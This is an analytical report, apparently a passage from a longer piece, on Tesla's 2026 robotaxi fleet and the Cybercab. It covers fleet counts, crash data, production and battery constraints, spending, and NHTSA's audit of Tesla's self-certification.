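Tesla's mileage supports the higher count. The company reported 380,000 driverless miles in late July and more than a million on 3 September, when it launched the Cybercab (James, 2026, *Tesla Robotaxi fleet hits one million*). That is at least 620,000 miles in about six weeks, or nearly 15,000 a day. With 84 cars, each would have had to drive about 175 miles a day, which is a lot but feasible for a taxi. With 28 cars, each would have had to drive about 530 miles a day, or 22 miles an hour around the clock without stopping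 to charge. The tracker's old figure must have been far too low for most of August.

### What Texas requires, and how many cars it counted

Tesla did not need Texas's permission to remove the human monitors from its robotaxis. The state allowed a driverless car on its roads if it could obey traffic law, carried a recording device, and was registered and insured, according to *Automated Vehicle (AV) Testing and Operation Support* from the US government's Alternative Fuels Data Center. Nevada was much stricter and gave Tesla permission to run ten cars when it had asked for 5,000.

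Texas tightened its rules on 28 May 2026. Companies that test or run driverless vehicles commercially must now tell the Department of Motor Vehicles how many they have and give the emergency services instructions for dealing with them. Tesla also had to certify its own cars, and declared them Level 4, according to The Next Web's *Tesla has 42 robotaxis in Texas. Waymo has 577* (2026). That label is Tesla's own judgement, not the result of a state test. On the standard scale, a Level 4 car drives itself within set limits, such as one city, and needs nobody to take over, while a Level 2 car needs a person to watch the road all the time. The Next Web also reports that Tesla had earlier classified its cars as Level 2. The two classifications don't necessarily conflict, since Tesla says its Texas robotaxis run different software from the version that needs a driver to watch the road.

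The new register provided the first official figures for Tesla's fleet. Several other counts from the same months cover different places and kinds of car.

| Date in 2026 | Place | Tesla | Waymo | What the Tesla figure counts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| By 12 May | Austin | about 50 | over 250 | cars in operation, from a presentation by city officials |
| 28 May | Texas | 42 | 577 | cars on the state register |
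| 5 June | Austin | about 20 | not given | cars running driverless, from press reports |
| 9 June | Texas | 59 | over 600 | cars on the state register |
| Mid-August | Austin | 54 | over 300 | driverless cars that Robotaxi Tracker saw in two weeks |

The city counted 50 Tesla robotaxis in Austin, but the state counted only 42 in all of Texas. The most likely explanation is that the city included every robotaxi, while the state included only those that Tesla had authorised for driverless rides, which would leave out cars with a monitor. Tesla may also have changed its fleet between the two counts.

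The figure of about 20 is the least certain. 刘 reported it two days after Tesla's metropolitan announcement and said all 20 were in Austin. A week earlier, Dnistran cited Robotaxi Tracker as showing roughly 30 driverless cars in Austin and six each in Dallas and Houston. Those add up to exactly 42, although the state register doesn't give cities. Since the tracker later turned out to be missing cars, 20 is best treated as a minimum.

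Waymo had about five times as many cars as Tesla in Austin and nearly fourteen times as many across Texas, because it also had cars in Dallas, Houston and San Antonio, where Tesla had few or none. Avride and Nuro were also ahead of Tesla, with 317 and 47 registered vehicles respectively, according to Quartz (2026). The register includes test vehicles, so some of these may not have been carrying passengers.

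Tesla's Austin service area was large for so few cars, at 245 square miles according to Tech Defused. Spread evenly, 20 cars would have had about 12 square miles each, and even the 54 cars in August would have had about four and a half. Fleet size is much better evidence of progress than service area, because a company can widen its area by changing a setting in its app, while each extra car costs money and has to work.

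### Long waits and odd drop-offs

Passengers noticed the shortage of cars. For Reuters' *Tesla's robotaxi rollout features Texas-sized wait times* (2026), a reporter in Austin checked the app eight times a day for three weeks in April 2026, or about 168 times. The wait was over 15 minutes on about half of the checks and at least 25 minutes on more than a quarter. No car was available on 27 per cent of the checks.

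The service was worse in Dallas, where another Reuters reporter needed nearly two hours for a five-mile trip from Southern Methodist University to City Hall. He spent 36 minutes trying to find a car and waited 19 more for it to come. The car then avoided the expressway, took nearly 35 minutes on smaller streets and dropped him a 15-minute walk from City Hall. Uber had offered an eight-minute wait and a 22-minute ride. On another trip the robotaxi missed the same left turn four times, and made it only after the reporter described the problem to a remote worker. In Houston a third reporter got one ride and then gave up on a second after half an hour.

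Such problems continued in Austin into June. One driverless car the Bloomberg reporter ordered arrived but wouldn't start, and the remote assistant suggested hailing another. Another car stopped in an alley and briefly blocked a truck. Cathie Wood, an investor and longtime supporter of Musk, called her ride "remarkable", but said Tesla had received a $75 ticket because of it.

Musk said in April that "convenience issues" were limiting the expansion, because the cars were "programmed for maximum safety" and could become "paranoid" and get stuck. Some wouldn't cross railway lines, and some kept circling a blocked road. Bryant Walker Smith, who teaches law at the University of South Carolina and studies automated vehicles, took these as signs that the technology wasn't ready and said Tesla was "clearly not confident" in its reliability.

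These two accounts are more compatible than they seem. A car that stops whenever it is unsure may be safe, but it can't run a taxi service without a lot of human help, and a company that knows this will keep its fleet small. Tesla also had good reason to be cautious, because General Motors' robotaxi company, Cruise, lost its California permit after one of its cars struck a pedestrian in 2023, and later closed. But caution doesn't excuse Musk's forecast of 500 cars, which he made only about two months before the deadline, when Tesla already knew how often its cars got stuck.

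Musk has also blamed regulators for the slow start. Regulators don't explain the slow start in Texas, where the state required almost nothing of Tesla before 28 May 2026 and Waymo built a fleet of hundreds. They didn't stop Tesla in California either, where by June 2026 it still hadn't taken the steps required to offer driverless rides. Nevada's ten cars are better evidence for his claim.

### The crashes with monitors aboard

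American companies must report crashes of their self-driving vehicles to NHTSA, even minor ones. Tesla's reports for July 2025 to April 2026 list 17 crashes in Austin, the latest in March. All 17 cars were Model Ys with a monitor aboard.

For most of that time, Tesla had NHTSA black out every description of what happened in these reports, as confidential business information. The reports still gave the date, the speed, the type of object and any injuries. Tesla's competitors published their descriptions. Electrek complained that nobody could tell whether Tesla's software was at fault, whether the monitor had reacted too late, or whether another driver had made the crash unavoidable. Tesla argued that publication would harm it financially because rivals could use the reports to judge its progress.

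In May 2026 Tesla released all 17 descriptions, which Alvarez (2026), in *Tesla's Robotaxi crashes in Austin from July 2025 to March 2026*, reprints in condensed form. They fall into these groups:

| What happened | Crashes |
|---|---|
| Another road user hit a stationary robotaxi | 6 |
| Another road user hit a slow-moving robotaxi | 2 |
| Tesla's software hit or scraped an object | 6 |
| A remote worker drove the car into an object | 2 |
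| A dog ran in front of the car | 1 |

Electrek's *Tesla finally reveals what happened in 17 'Robotaxi' crashes* concludes that most of the crashes weren't the software's fault, and the crash descriptions support that. But Tesla is also responsible for its remote workers. Between them, the software and the remote workers hit objects in eight of the 17 crashes, the same number that other road users caused.

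The average speed was under 6 miles an hour. At a red light, a bicycle taxi clipped one robotaxi's mirror, and the bicycle rack on the front of a city bus scraped another. The software's own mistakes included reversing into a wooden electricity pole at 1 mile an hour, driving into a metal chain at a car park entrance, and catching a mirror on a trailer hitch at 18 miles an hour. Several of these objects were thin or low, and Electrek suspects that radar or ultrasonic sensors would have helped. The car that hit the dog braked and swerved first but struck it at 27 miles an hour, and the dog ran off.

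Two people had minor injuries, both in July 2025. One was hurt when a remote worker drove a stuck car over a kerb and into a metal fence. The other, a monitor, reported pain and went to hospital for an examination after an SUV hit the back of a robotaxi that was creeping forward at a junction. Claims Journal's *Tesla's Austin Robotaxis Report 14 Crashes in First Eight Months* (2026) says Tesla didn't mention the hospital visit until it filed an amended report in December. Recent crash reports may therefore understate how serious the crashes were until they are corrected.

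Lieutenant William White of the Austin police, who oversees the safety of self-driving vehicles for the city, told Reuters in May that Tesla had had no major crashes or traffic citations there. His main concern was speeding. On test rides in 2025, the cars consistently went 5 miles an hour over the limit, and Tesla told him it was safer to keep up with traffic.

### What the mileage can and can't show

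Tesla said in October 2025 that its robotaxis had driven 250,000 miles. Electrek calculated a rate of one crash every 62,500 miles, based on the four crashes known at the time. The full list now shows seven crashes by the end of September and an eighth in October, so the true rate was about one every 31,000 to 36,000 miles. By February 2026, the robotaxis had driven roughly 800,000 paid miles and had 14 reported crashes, or one every 57,000 miles, an estimate by Electrek that Fortune (2026) repeated.

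Fourteen crashes are too few to give a precise rate. If the robotaxis kept driving the same way, their long-run rate could plausibly be anywhere from one crash every 34,000 miles to one every 105,000. Both are much worse than the benchmarks for human drivers in EVXL's *Tesla's Own Data Shows Its Robotaxis Crash 4x More Than Human Drivers* (2026). The headline's "4x" comes from Tesla's statement that its average customer has a minor collision every 229,000 miles. EVXL also uses a rate of one crash every 500,000 miles, which it attributes to NHTSA, and an estimate of one every 200,000 that includes unreported minor collisions.

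The comparison is still unfair to Tesla, because it had to report incidents such as touching a kerb at 2 miles an hour while parking, which few people would report. Human averages also include long motorway journeys, where drivers meet fewer parked trucks and bicycle taxis per mile than in the middle of Austin. The estimate of one crash every 200,000 miles includes an adjustment for unreported bumps, but it is hard to know how many there are. "Four times worse than a human" is therefore too precise. It would be equally wrong to exclude robotaxi crashes that others caused, because the human figures include drivers who were not at fault.

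The monitors, however, bias the comparison in Tesla's favor, and Tesla has never published how often they stepped in. If they prevented one crash for every one that happened, the software alone would have crashed about every 29,000 miles. But they might equally have prevented almost none. The 17 descriptions don't show how many crashes the monitors prevented, because Tesla doesn't have to report those.

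Driverless miles avoid that problem, but Tesla had few of them before September. Elluswamy told investors in July that the company had driven more than 380,000 miles with "zero notable incidents", but he didn't define "notable". The figure must refer to driverless miles, since the whole fleet had covered twice as many by February. By Tesla's own benchmark, an average customer would have had one or two minor collisions over the same distance. Americans drive roughly 80 million miles for every road death, so 380,000 miles without one is too short a distance to judge the rate of fatal crashes.

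*Tesla Robotaxi caused no crashes or accidents in a month* (Alvarez, 2026) describes two collisions involving driverless Teslas in the federal data for mid-June to mid-July 2026. In both, a human driver hit a stationary Tesla with no passengers, and nobody was hurt. A crash in Houston that summer was harder to classify because Tesla named a remote operator as the driver, the first time it had done so in the 22 reports it had filed by then, according to Electrek (2026).

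Remote workers could be doing some of the job that monitors in the cars used to do. Tesla doesn't disclose how often they step in or how many cars each of them looks after, and onlookers can't tell from an empty front seat how much help a car needs. A robotaxi that needs help once a month is close to the business Musk has promised, while one that needs help on every trip still relies on a human minder.

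## How the Cybercab is built and what limits its production

Tesla started its driverless service with Model Ys because it already had them, but it designed the Cybercab for the job. Musk unveiled the Cybercab at a film studio near Los Angeles in October 2024, and said production would start before 2027 and the car would cost less than $30,000. The standard version has no controls for a driver, but Loynds (2026) notes in *Tesla Cybercabs Are Facing An Unexpected Limitation That's Slowing Down Production* that some Cybercabs have steering wheels. These would have been useful to Tesla's engineers in the test drives on public roads that began in the second quarter of 2026.

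### Targets and results

Tesla built the first Cybercab in Texas in February 2026 and started production in April, meeting its target. In October 2025 it had told investors that production would start in the second quarter of 2026, according to Dolphin Research's *Tesla (3Q25 Minutes)* (2025).

Volume production is harder to judge, because the term has no fixed meaning. Musk said in October 2024 that he was confident of reaching it in 2026, and Tesla repeated the goal in July 2025, as Teslarati reported. Tesla's *TSLA Q1 2026 Update* (2026), an April letter to shareholders, still forecast volume production that year and listed the Cybercab as in pilot production. Tesla's *Q2 2026 Update* (2026), released in July, changed the status to "Production". But its outlook no longer mentioned the Cybercab, although it named the Semi, the Optimus humanoid robot and a large battery for power grids as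 products due to enter production in 2026.

Some reports treated the Cybercab's omission from the list of products about to start production as a sign that Tesla had given up on volume production in 2026. That may be right, but the car may have been left off because it was already in production. The omission is weak evidence of a delay, and the lack of any published output figure is a better reason for doubt.

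| Target set in | Target | Position in October 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| October 2024 | Cybercab production before 2027 | Met in April 2026 |
| October 2024 | Volume production in 2026 | In production, output unpublished |
| October 2024 | At least 2 million Cybercabs a year, eventually | Capacity of over 125,000 a year |
| October 2025 | Production in the second quarter of 2026 | Met |
| October 2025 | 3 million Teslas of all models a year by October 2027 | 1.86 million a year |

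The Cybercab was supposed to provide most of the increase needed to meet the last target. In the third quarter of 2026 Tesla built 464,391 vehicles, an annual rate of 1.86 million. That rate was only about 68,000 higher than in the same quarter of 2025, so with half the time gone Tesla still had to add more than 1.1 million vehicles a year.

Tesla doesn't publish a separate count of Cybercabs. Tesla (2026) reported producing 457,387 Model 3s and Model Ys in the quarter and 7,004 "Other Models". If the 7,004 includes Cybercabs, Tesla built well under that number of them, since it was also building Cybertrucks. But Tesla may leave out cars it keeps for its own fleet, in which case the production figures give no upper limit on how many Cybercabs it built. According to a footnote in the July letter, Tesla adds driverless robotaxis to its running total of deliveries once they enter commercial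 service, so a finished Cybercab waiting in a car park would not count as a delivery.

### Building the car in sections

In most car factories, robots weld pressed metal panels into a complete body shell, which then passes through primer baths, paint booths and ovens. The painted shell moves down an assembly line, where workers reach or climb through the door openings to fit the wiring, carpets, dashboard and seats. Only a few people can work inside the shell at once.

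Tesla calls its alternative "unboxed", because the car doesn't become a closed box until near the end. It presented the idea to investors in March 2023 and later chose it for the Cybercab. The main steps are:

1. Tesla makes the front, the back, the two sides and the floor as separate sections, at the same time.
2. Workers and robots fit parts to each section while it is still open. They can bolt the seats to the floor, for example, without having to manoeuvre them through a door.
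3. Tesla tests each section, so that it can fix a fault before other parts cover it.
4. The sections come together at final assembly, where robots and workers join them.
5. The outer panels go on. They are plastic, and the gold colour comes from the moulding process, so the car needs no conventional paint shop for them.

If each of the five sections needs 20 minutes of work and joining them takes 10, building a car in sequence would take 110 minutes (5 × 20 + 10). Building the sections in parallel would cut that to 30 (20 + 10). Each car would spend less time in the factory, and Tesla would have less money tied up in half-built cars.

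This doesn't by itself mean that Tesla can build more cars per hour. A conventional line can finish a car every minute, even though each takes many hours to pass through, because it holds hundreds of cars. The rate of both conventional and unboxed lines depends on the slowest station. If joining the sections takes a minute, building a car every 10 seconds requires six joining stations working in parallel.

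The larger savings should come from space, labour and paint. In 2023 Tesla predicted that the method would shrink a factory by more than 40 per cent and cut production costs by up to half. Its representatives have since said that the Cybercab needs a fifth to a tenth as many final-assembly stations as the Model Y, Loynds reports. That count excludes the stations where Tesla now builds the sections. The Cybercab would also need fewer stations under any method, because it has two seats, two doors and no steering wheel or pedals. A fair comparison would use the total space and labour for each car, which Tesla hasn't published.

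Tesla has shown that it can build working cars with this method, but not that it can build one every few seconds or at half the cost. Sections finished separately have to fit together precisely, and small errors in several of them can add up to a door that doesn't close or a seal that leaks. A shortage of any one section also stops final assembly, even if all the others are ready.

### A car every ten seconds

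Musk's long-term aim is for a line to finish one Cybercab every 10 seconds. A line that never stopped would make about 3.15 million cars a year at that rate, or 6.3 million at one every five seconds. But factories stop for maintenance, breakdowns and shift changes. A line that ran 20 hours a day for 250 days a year would make 1.8 million at the 10-second rate, about as many vehicles as all of Tesla's factories now build in a year.

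The installed capacity in Texas is far lower, at more than 125,000 cars a year. Over a whole year, that averages one car about every four minutes, or a twenty-fifth of Musk's rate. Tesla warns beside its capacity table that installed capacity is not the current production rate, and the gap can be large. The Cybertruck has the same listed capacity, but Tesla built at most 28,000 a year at the third-quarter pace (7,004 × 4).

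Ten seconds is also very little time for a person to pick up, position and fasten a part. Tesla would have to use robots for most of the work or divide the cars among several slower stations. Robots can be extremely fast, but adding more of them means more machines that can break down.

Tesla's newest plan sets a lower target for each production line, though the total is still very large. According to Potter's *Tesla Bets $3.3 Billion On Cybercab Production At Giga Berlin*, Tesla announced on 16 November 2026 that it would spend 3 billion euros expanding its German factory, where a new building would eventually make up to 1 million Cybercabs a year. That would be one every 32 seconds, running nonstop. The investment is 3,000 euros for each car of annual capacity, which would be cheap if Tesla achieved it. Construction is due in 2027 and the first cars in 2029, so the plan won't affect how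 many Cybercabs Tesla can build in the next two years.

### Why the start was slow

In January 2026 Musk warned that early production of the Cybercab would be "agonizingly slow", because almost everything about the car and its production line was new. He expected production to become extremely fast later. Carmakers call this increase a ramp, and it usually follows an S-shaped curve, starting slowly, then rising steeply and levelling off near the planned rate.

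A new line starts slowly because many things have to work at the same time. If a line has 100 stations that each work 99 per cent of the time, and a fault at any station stops the line, it will run only 37 per cent of the time (0.99 to the power of 100). Raising each station to 99.9 per cent would keep the line running 90 per cent of the time. Factories reduce the problem by keeping some half-finished cars between stations, but engineers still have to find and fix hundreds of small faults, many of which appear only when the line speeds up. Suppliers go through the same process with their own new parts.

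Musk's warning was therefore reasonable and, unusually for him, set expectations low. But faults in a new production line weren't the only reason to build few cars in the first months. Rhodes (2026), in *Musk says Tesla Cybercab ramp will reach higher output later*, reported in early July that output was rising while Tesla still had to validate the software. That month Tesla was offering Cybercab rides only to employees, on the grounds of the Texas factory. Finished Cybercabs had to wait for the software, and if engineers found a fault in the meantime, Tesla might have to fix it in every car already built.

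By the autumn Tesla was deliberately limiting production. Lars Moravy, its vice president of vehicle engineering, told the YouTube channel Munro Live that the Cybercab line didn't run every day and that production was "currently outpacing our deployments". Loynds reported this in late November, but AutoSpies' *Tesla Is Building Cybercabs Faster Than It Can Deploy Them* (2026) dates from 27 October, so production was outpacing deployment before Musk announced that he wanted the Cybertruck's factory space for more Cybercabs.

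Moravy attributed the mismatch to how quickly Tesla can build the car. This may be true, but fast production creates a surplus only if Tesla is slower to put the cars into service. Loynds blames differing state and city rules. Those rules do restrict where Tesla can send Cybercabs, though Texas, where the service began, had some of the lightest in the country. Tesla's own caution probably mattered too. In July Musk said the company was expanding the taxi service carefully to ensure safety, according to Axios' *Tesla's push into AI and robotics is proving costly* (2026).

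Low output in autumn 2026 is thus poor evidence that the unboxed method has either failed or succeeded, since a line that stands idle on some days hasn't had to run at full speed for weeks at a time.

### The battery shortage

While Tesla was idling its Cybercab line, it told shareholders that it couldn't get enough batteries for its vehicles. In July it called battery pack capacity "the main limiting factor to near-term vehicle production volume increase" and said this applied to its production worldwide. In October it again said battery availability was limiting car output but did not quantify the effect, according to EconoTimes' *Tesla Reports Four-Year High in Passenger-Vehicle Backlog; Cites Battery Limits* (2026).

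Other figures make the shortage believable. Tesla delivered about 22,000 more vehicles than it built in the third quarter, and its stock of unsold cars fell from 15 days of sales to 11. *特斯拉加速切割“旧故事”，马斯克回应“FSD入华”* (苏, 2026) lists capacities from the October letter that add up to at least 2.5 million passenger vehicles a year. Tesla was building at no more than 74 per cent of that rate, even though its order backlog was the largest in four years. Something other than assembly lines was therefore limiting production, at least of the Model 3 and Model Y, which make up nearly all of Tesla's output.

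Besides cells, a battery pack contains cooling, wiring, electronics to monitor the cells, and a strong case, so a carmaker can have plenty of cells and still be short of packs. The July letter was specifically about packs. Ending Cybertruck production would free cells at once, but Tesla might have to change the equipment that assembles truck packs before it could make Cybercab packs.

The two vehicles use the same type of battery cell, the 4680, a cylinder 46 millimetres across and 80 tall. Tesla makes it in Texas, where it lists capacity of more than 40 gigawatt-hours a year. In the July letter, Tesla wrote that it was increasing production of these cells for the Cybercab, the Semi and additional Model Ys. It didn't mention the Cybertruck, which has used them from the start. The two vehicles' cells may not be interchangeable, because Tesla has changed the 4680's chemistry and internal design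 over the years.

Tesla's letters don't include the size of either battery pack. The Cybertruck's is usually given as about 123 kilowatt-hours, and before production started, Tesla's engineers indicated that the Cybercab's would be less than 50. If these figures are right, the cells in one Cybertruck would make about two and a half Cybercab packs at 50 kilowatt-hours each, or three at 40.

Using the larger Cybercab pack, the same assumptions give a sense of how much battery supply each plan would need.

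| Vehicles in a year | Cells needed | Share of 40 GWh |
|---|---|---|
| 15,400 Cybertrucks (the 2026 American sales pace) | 1.9 GWh | 5% |
| 125,000 Cybercabs (the listed capacity) | 6.3 GWh | 16% |
| 3.15 million Cybercabs (one every 10 seconds) | 158 GWh | 394% |

The cells used in a year's Cybertrucks would be enough for about 38,000 Cybercabs. That is a lot compared with Tesla's robotaxi fleet in 2026, but only a little over 1 per cent of what Musk's ten-second line would build in a year. Cybercabs built at the ten-second rate would need almost four times the listed output of the Texas cell factory, not counting any 4680 cells for the Model Y or Semi. Cells could therefore become the Cybercab's main constraint if production approached Musk's target.

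Battery packs don't seem to have been the main constraint on Cybercab production in October 2026, since Tesla had a surplus of finished Cybercabs. The pack shortage mainly affected vehicles that had buyers waiting. This gave Tesla another reason not to run the Cybercab line every day, because the cells in an idle robotaxi could have gone into a Model Y that a customer had already ordered.

Loynds reports that the Cybercab's battery pack consists of modules and that Tesla can replace a faulty one without removing the whole pack. Quicker repairs would reduce the time each taxi spends out of service, so Tesla could carry the same number of passengers with fewer cars.

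### What Tesla spent in 2026

Tesla's capital spending, the money that goes into factories, machines and other long-lasting equipment, rose sharply in 2026. The company first planned to spend about $20 billion that year, then raised the figure to more than $25 billion in April. It confirmed the higher figure in July but went back to "in excess of $20 billion" in October. Lambert (2026) points out in *Tesla (TSLA) quietly cuts 2026 capex guidance to $20B* that Tesla disclosed the reduction in a filing to the securities regulator but not in that day's letter to shareholders.

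Tesla's $25 billion July plan covered the Cybercab along with self-driving technology, the Optimus robot, computing for artificial intelligence, batteries, computer chips and solar panels (S&P Global, 2026). Tesla doesn't say how much of the money is for the Cybercab. In its October filing, it attributes the year's spending mainly to computing and data centres, and also mentions factory ramp-ups and the fleet it operates itself. The Cybercab's share is probably modest, because Tesla had already installed the Texas line by July, and the far larger German project is supposed to cost 3 billion euros over several years.

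Tesla's free cash flow, the cash from its operations minus its capital spending, was negative in the second quarter but positive over the first nine months as a whole.

| 2026 | Cash from operations | Capital spending | Free cash flow |
|---|---|---|---|
| First quarter | $3.94bn | $2.49bn | $1.44bn |
| Second quarter | $4.70bn | $5.79bn | −$1.09bn |
| Third quarter | $6.26bn | $4.73bn | $1.53bn |
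| Nine months | $14.90bn | $13.01bn | $1.88bn |

Tesla's third-quarter cash flow looks better than it was because about $2.6 billion came from changes in working capital, such as selling down inventory or paying suppliers later, which a company can't repeat indefinitely. Without that money, free cash flow would have been about −$1.1 billion. Tesla had also booked $3.67 billion of equipment and construction that it hadn't yet paid for, $1.04 billion more than at the end of June. Paying for these will reduce its cash in later quarters.

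To reach even $20 billion, Tesla had to spend about $7 billion in the last three months of the year, more than in any earlier quarter of 2026. If operations brought in as much cash as in the third quarter, free cash flow would be roughly −$0.7 billion. Under the old plan, Tesla would have had to spend about $12 billion that quarter, and free cash flow would have been nearly −$6 billion. Tesla could have afforded that with its $45 billion in cash and short-term investments, so it didn't need to close the Cybertruck line to pay for its plans.

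Vaibhav Taneja, Tesla's finance chief, said the figure was lower because Tesla was managing the spending efficiently and wanted to pay for most of it from operating cash, according to 财联社's *特斯拉Q3财报* (2026). Haris Khurshid, chief investment officer of Karobaar Capital, asked whether Tesla was only moving the spending to later quarters or whether its robotaxi and robot businesses were developing much more slowly than expected. The unpaid bills suggest that timing explains some of the difference. Slower development would also fit what Moravy said about the Cybercab, since Tesla has little reason to rush spending on the next production line when it can't yet use all the cars from the first.

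## The Cybercab's entry into service and the federal safety inquiry

Tesla began carrying passengers in Cybercabs on 3 September 2026, at first only in Austin. At the time, it could run 314 cars without a driver in Texas, including 45 Cybercabs, according to Engadget's *Tesla starts offering Cybercab robotaxi rides*, which cites The New York Times. TechRadar, citing Reuters, also gives 45 Cybercabs but puts the number of autonomous Teslas on the state register at 420. That total may include cars that Tesla had registered but not yet authorised for driverless rides. It wasn't clear how many of the 45 Cybercabs were carrying passengers and how many were only for testing.

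Musk advertised the launch on X as "A Storm of Cybercabs". Condon (2026) reported in *A Storm of Cybercabs* that dozens went onto the streets that day, which fits the state's figure. Musk did not attend the launch event. The guests included a handful of Tesla influencers, some of whom took the first rides. Alvarez (2026) reported in *Tesla Cybercab to launch public rides in Austin Sept 4* that everyone else could ride from 5 p.m. the next day. Passengers couldn't request a Cybercab. Tesla's app chose the car based on group size and availability, so a group of three would always get a Model Y.

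Basenor's *Tesla Cybercab First Rides* reports that early riders described the trips as "solid and extremely confident", with a two-minute wait and fares close to half those of a Model Y. These reports are weak evidence, because Basenor sells accessories to Tesla owners and people whom Tesla invites to a launch are likely to enjoy it. The two-minute wait is also a poor guide to normal waits, since few people could order a car that day. Nobody seems to have checked the Cybercab's waiting times as systematically as Reuters checked the Model Y's in April.

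Riding in a Cybercab also takes more trust than riding in a Model Y, because passengers have no controls to grab. In a Pew Research Center survey in February 2026, seven in ten American adults said they were "not too" or "not at all" comfortable with riding in a driverless car. Only 7 per cent were very or extremely comfortable, but that is still roughly 19 million people, far more than 45 two-seat cars could carry, so public unease did not limit the service in September.

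Tesla's shares rose by more than 5 per cent on the day of the launch. The safety regulator NHTSA then announced that it was investigating whether the car was legal, and the shares fell by nearly 6 per cent the day after the launch. Stan (2026), in *Tesla self-certified the Cybercab. NHTSA is now investigating*, attributes the fall partly to the investigation and partly to disappointment with Tesla's news about the Cybercab.

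### Who decides that a car is legal

In the United States, NHTSA writes the Federal Motor Vehicle Safety Standards, the carmaker tests its own vehicle and certifies that it complies, and the regulator may check afterwards. In the European Union, by contrast, a carmaker must get government approval for a new model before selling it. Stan points out that every carmaker certifies every model itself under the US system, so Tesla didn't invent a shortcut when it did this for the Cybercab.

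NHTSA doesn't audit every certification. It investigates only when it believes a vehicle might break the rules, according to Condon (2026) in *Federal regulators are investigating Musk's new steering-wheel-free Cybercabs a day after launch*. This saves time and paperwork for an ordinary car, whose maker can be fairly sure it complies, but the maker of an unconventional car may build thousands before learning that the regulator disagrees that it complies.

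Some requirements in the standards set a level of performance, such as the distance in which a car must stop, while others specify equipment. The Cybercab's difficulty is almost entirely with the equipment requirements. Standard 135, on brakes, contains both kinds. NHTSA wrote it in 1995, when every car had a driver, and it requires a foot pedal for the main brakes and a hand or foot control for the parking brake. The Cybercab has no pedal, so it doesn't meet the pedal requirement, however short its stopping distance.

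Other standards require mirrors, or turn signals that switch off automatically when the driver turns the steering wheel back. No standard requires an accelerator pedal, as NHTSA confirmed for Commercial Carrier Journal's *DOT ready to put the brakes on brake pedal requirement*. The Cybercab can therefore omit the accelerator without breaking a rule, but omitting the brake pedal might break one.

NHTSA dealt with part of the problem in 2022, when it adapted 13 standards to driverless vehicles and defined the term "manually operated driving controls" so that a rule could apply only to cars that have them. Tesla North's *Tesla Found a Way to Mass Produce Its Robotaxi* (2026) explained in April that Tesla had designed the Cybercab to comply with "updated" standards. But those 13 standards cover protecting people in a crash, and NHTSA hadn't changed the standards for brakes, mirrors and lights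 by the time the Cybercab went into service.

### How Zoox got an exemption

A carmaker whose vehicle doesn't meet a standard can ask NHTSA for an exemption under Part 555 of the federal regulations. It has to show that the vehicle is at least as safe overall as one that complies. WardsAuto notes that an exemption covers at most 2,500 vehicles a year, and that Tesla hadn't applied for one when the Cybercab entered service.

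Zoox, a robotaxi company owned by Amazon, has tried both self-certification and an exemption. In 2022 it certified that its vehicle, a small carriage with no steering wheel or pedals, met all the federal safety standards, as Tesla did with the Cybercab four years later. NHTSA opened an investigation. According to Axios' *Tesla's Cybercab triggers regulatory game of chicken* (2026), the standoff lasted about two years, until Zoox gave in and applied for an exemption.

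NHTSA granted Zoox a limited exemption in 2025 to demonstrate its vehicles on public roads, and closed the investigation without ruling on whether Zoox's original certification had been valid. As a condition, Zoox had to remove or cover any statement that the vehicles met all the federal standards, Just Auto reported. The exemption applied only to vehicles named in an appendix to NHTSA's letter, so Zoox had to ask again before adding more. Because the validity of Zoox's certification was never decided, the central legal question remains open, which makes it harder to predict what will happen to Tesla.

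Zoox still needed permission to charge for rides. NHTSA published Zoox's application for public comment in March 2026 and approved it that summer. This was the first commercial exemption for a robotaxi under a process that NHTSA had streamlined in 2025. The exemption covers parts of eight standards and runs from 31 July 2026 to 31 July 2028. It allows Zoox to build up to 2,500 vehicles a year, or at most 5,000 in total.

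The exemption also gives NHTSA a say in how Zoox runs its service. The agency will issue "Operational Authorizations", which it can widen as Zoox's software improves (NHTSA, 2026). The law firm Baker Donelson describes this as a way to expand an operator's scope in steps under continuing supervision. Tesla faces no such conditions on its Cybercabs, and Texas imposes few of its own.

The cap matters even more to Tesla than the supervision. The limit of 2,500 cars a year is 2 per cent of the annual Cybercab capacity of 125,000 that Tesla lists for Texas, or about a week's production at full capacity. When asked about an exemption in April, Tesla said it didn't need one.

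### The argument over the missing pedal

Tesla hasn't published its legal reasoning, but judging from NHTSA's questions, it probably decided that some requirements don't apply to a car without manual controls. For example, a rule about how a turn signal responds to the steering wheel seems to apply only to cars that have a steering wheel. On this reading, the rule doesn't require a car to have one.

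The purpose of the rules also favours Tesla. A brake pedal lets a driver stop the car, and the Cybercab has no driver. Sidley's *NHTSA Proposes Amending Federal Brake Standards for Autonomous Vehicles* (2026), an analysis by another law firm, mentions that a pedal could make the car more dangerous, because a passenger might press it by accident and override the software. NHTSA accepted that a car can be safe without a pedal when it exempted Zoox from parts of the brake standard.

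But the roof rack comparison fails for the brake rule, which requires the equipment instead of merely regulating it. The rule reads "The service brakes shall be activated by means of a foot control", with no qualifier such as "if the car has one". NHTSA has also told Tesla in writing that no carmaker can certify compliance with this provision without a foot-operated brake.

NHTSA's other decisions also suggest that the brake standard requires a pedal even in a driverless car, since Zoox needed an exemption from the standard and NHTSA is amending it. Regulators sometimes amend a rule just to clarify it, and Tesla could argue that this is such a case, but the argument is less convincing because NHTSA has insisted that the old rule stays in force until it finishes the new one. Tesla's reading is plausible for the turn signals but weak for the brakes, and a car has to meet every standard that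 applies to it.

Tesla may also have an argument based on removable controls. NHTSA describes the Cybercab as lacking "permanently attached" manual controls, and some Cybercabs have steering wheels. Tesla might have certified the car with a wheel and pedals, then removed them before it carried passengers, but federal law forbids carmakers from disabling equipment that a safety standard requires. No public evidence shows that Tesla certified the car this way, though NHTSA considered it likely enough to ask Tesla about it.

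### The audit

NHTSA opened its investigation, Audit Query AQ26002, on 3 September, the day of the first rides, and announced it the next day. NHTSA's one-page opening document, *Tesla Cybercab FMVSS Certification* (2026), says the agency will examine "the process and technical data" behind Tesla's certification and how far Tesla relied on deciding that some standards didn't apply. Gear Live's *Tesla Said the Cybercab Is Legal. NHTSA Wants to See the Homework* (2026) notes that no crash prompted the audit.

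The document lists an estimated 1,000 Cybercabs as under investigation. Most of them can't have been carrying passengers if Texas had only 45 registered, and NHTSA says that Tesla started with "a small number". ABC News' *Feds launch probe into Tesla's deployment of Cybercab vehicles* (2026) misread the estimate as meaning that Tesla was putting about 1,000 Cybercabs into service in Austin.

NHTSA's estimate of 1,000 is also the best public clue to how many Cybercabs Tesla had built. If it is roughly right, Tesla had made about 200 a month since production started in April, and 19 out of 20 were not yet on the Texas register. This fits Moravy's later statement that production was outpacing deployment. But the figure is very rough. A month later, in another file, NHTSA used the same estimate for Tesla's 2026 Model Y and Cybercab robotaxis combined.

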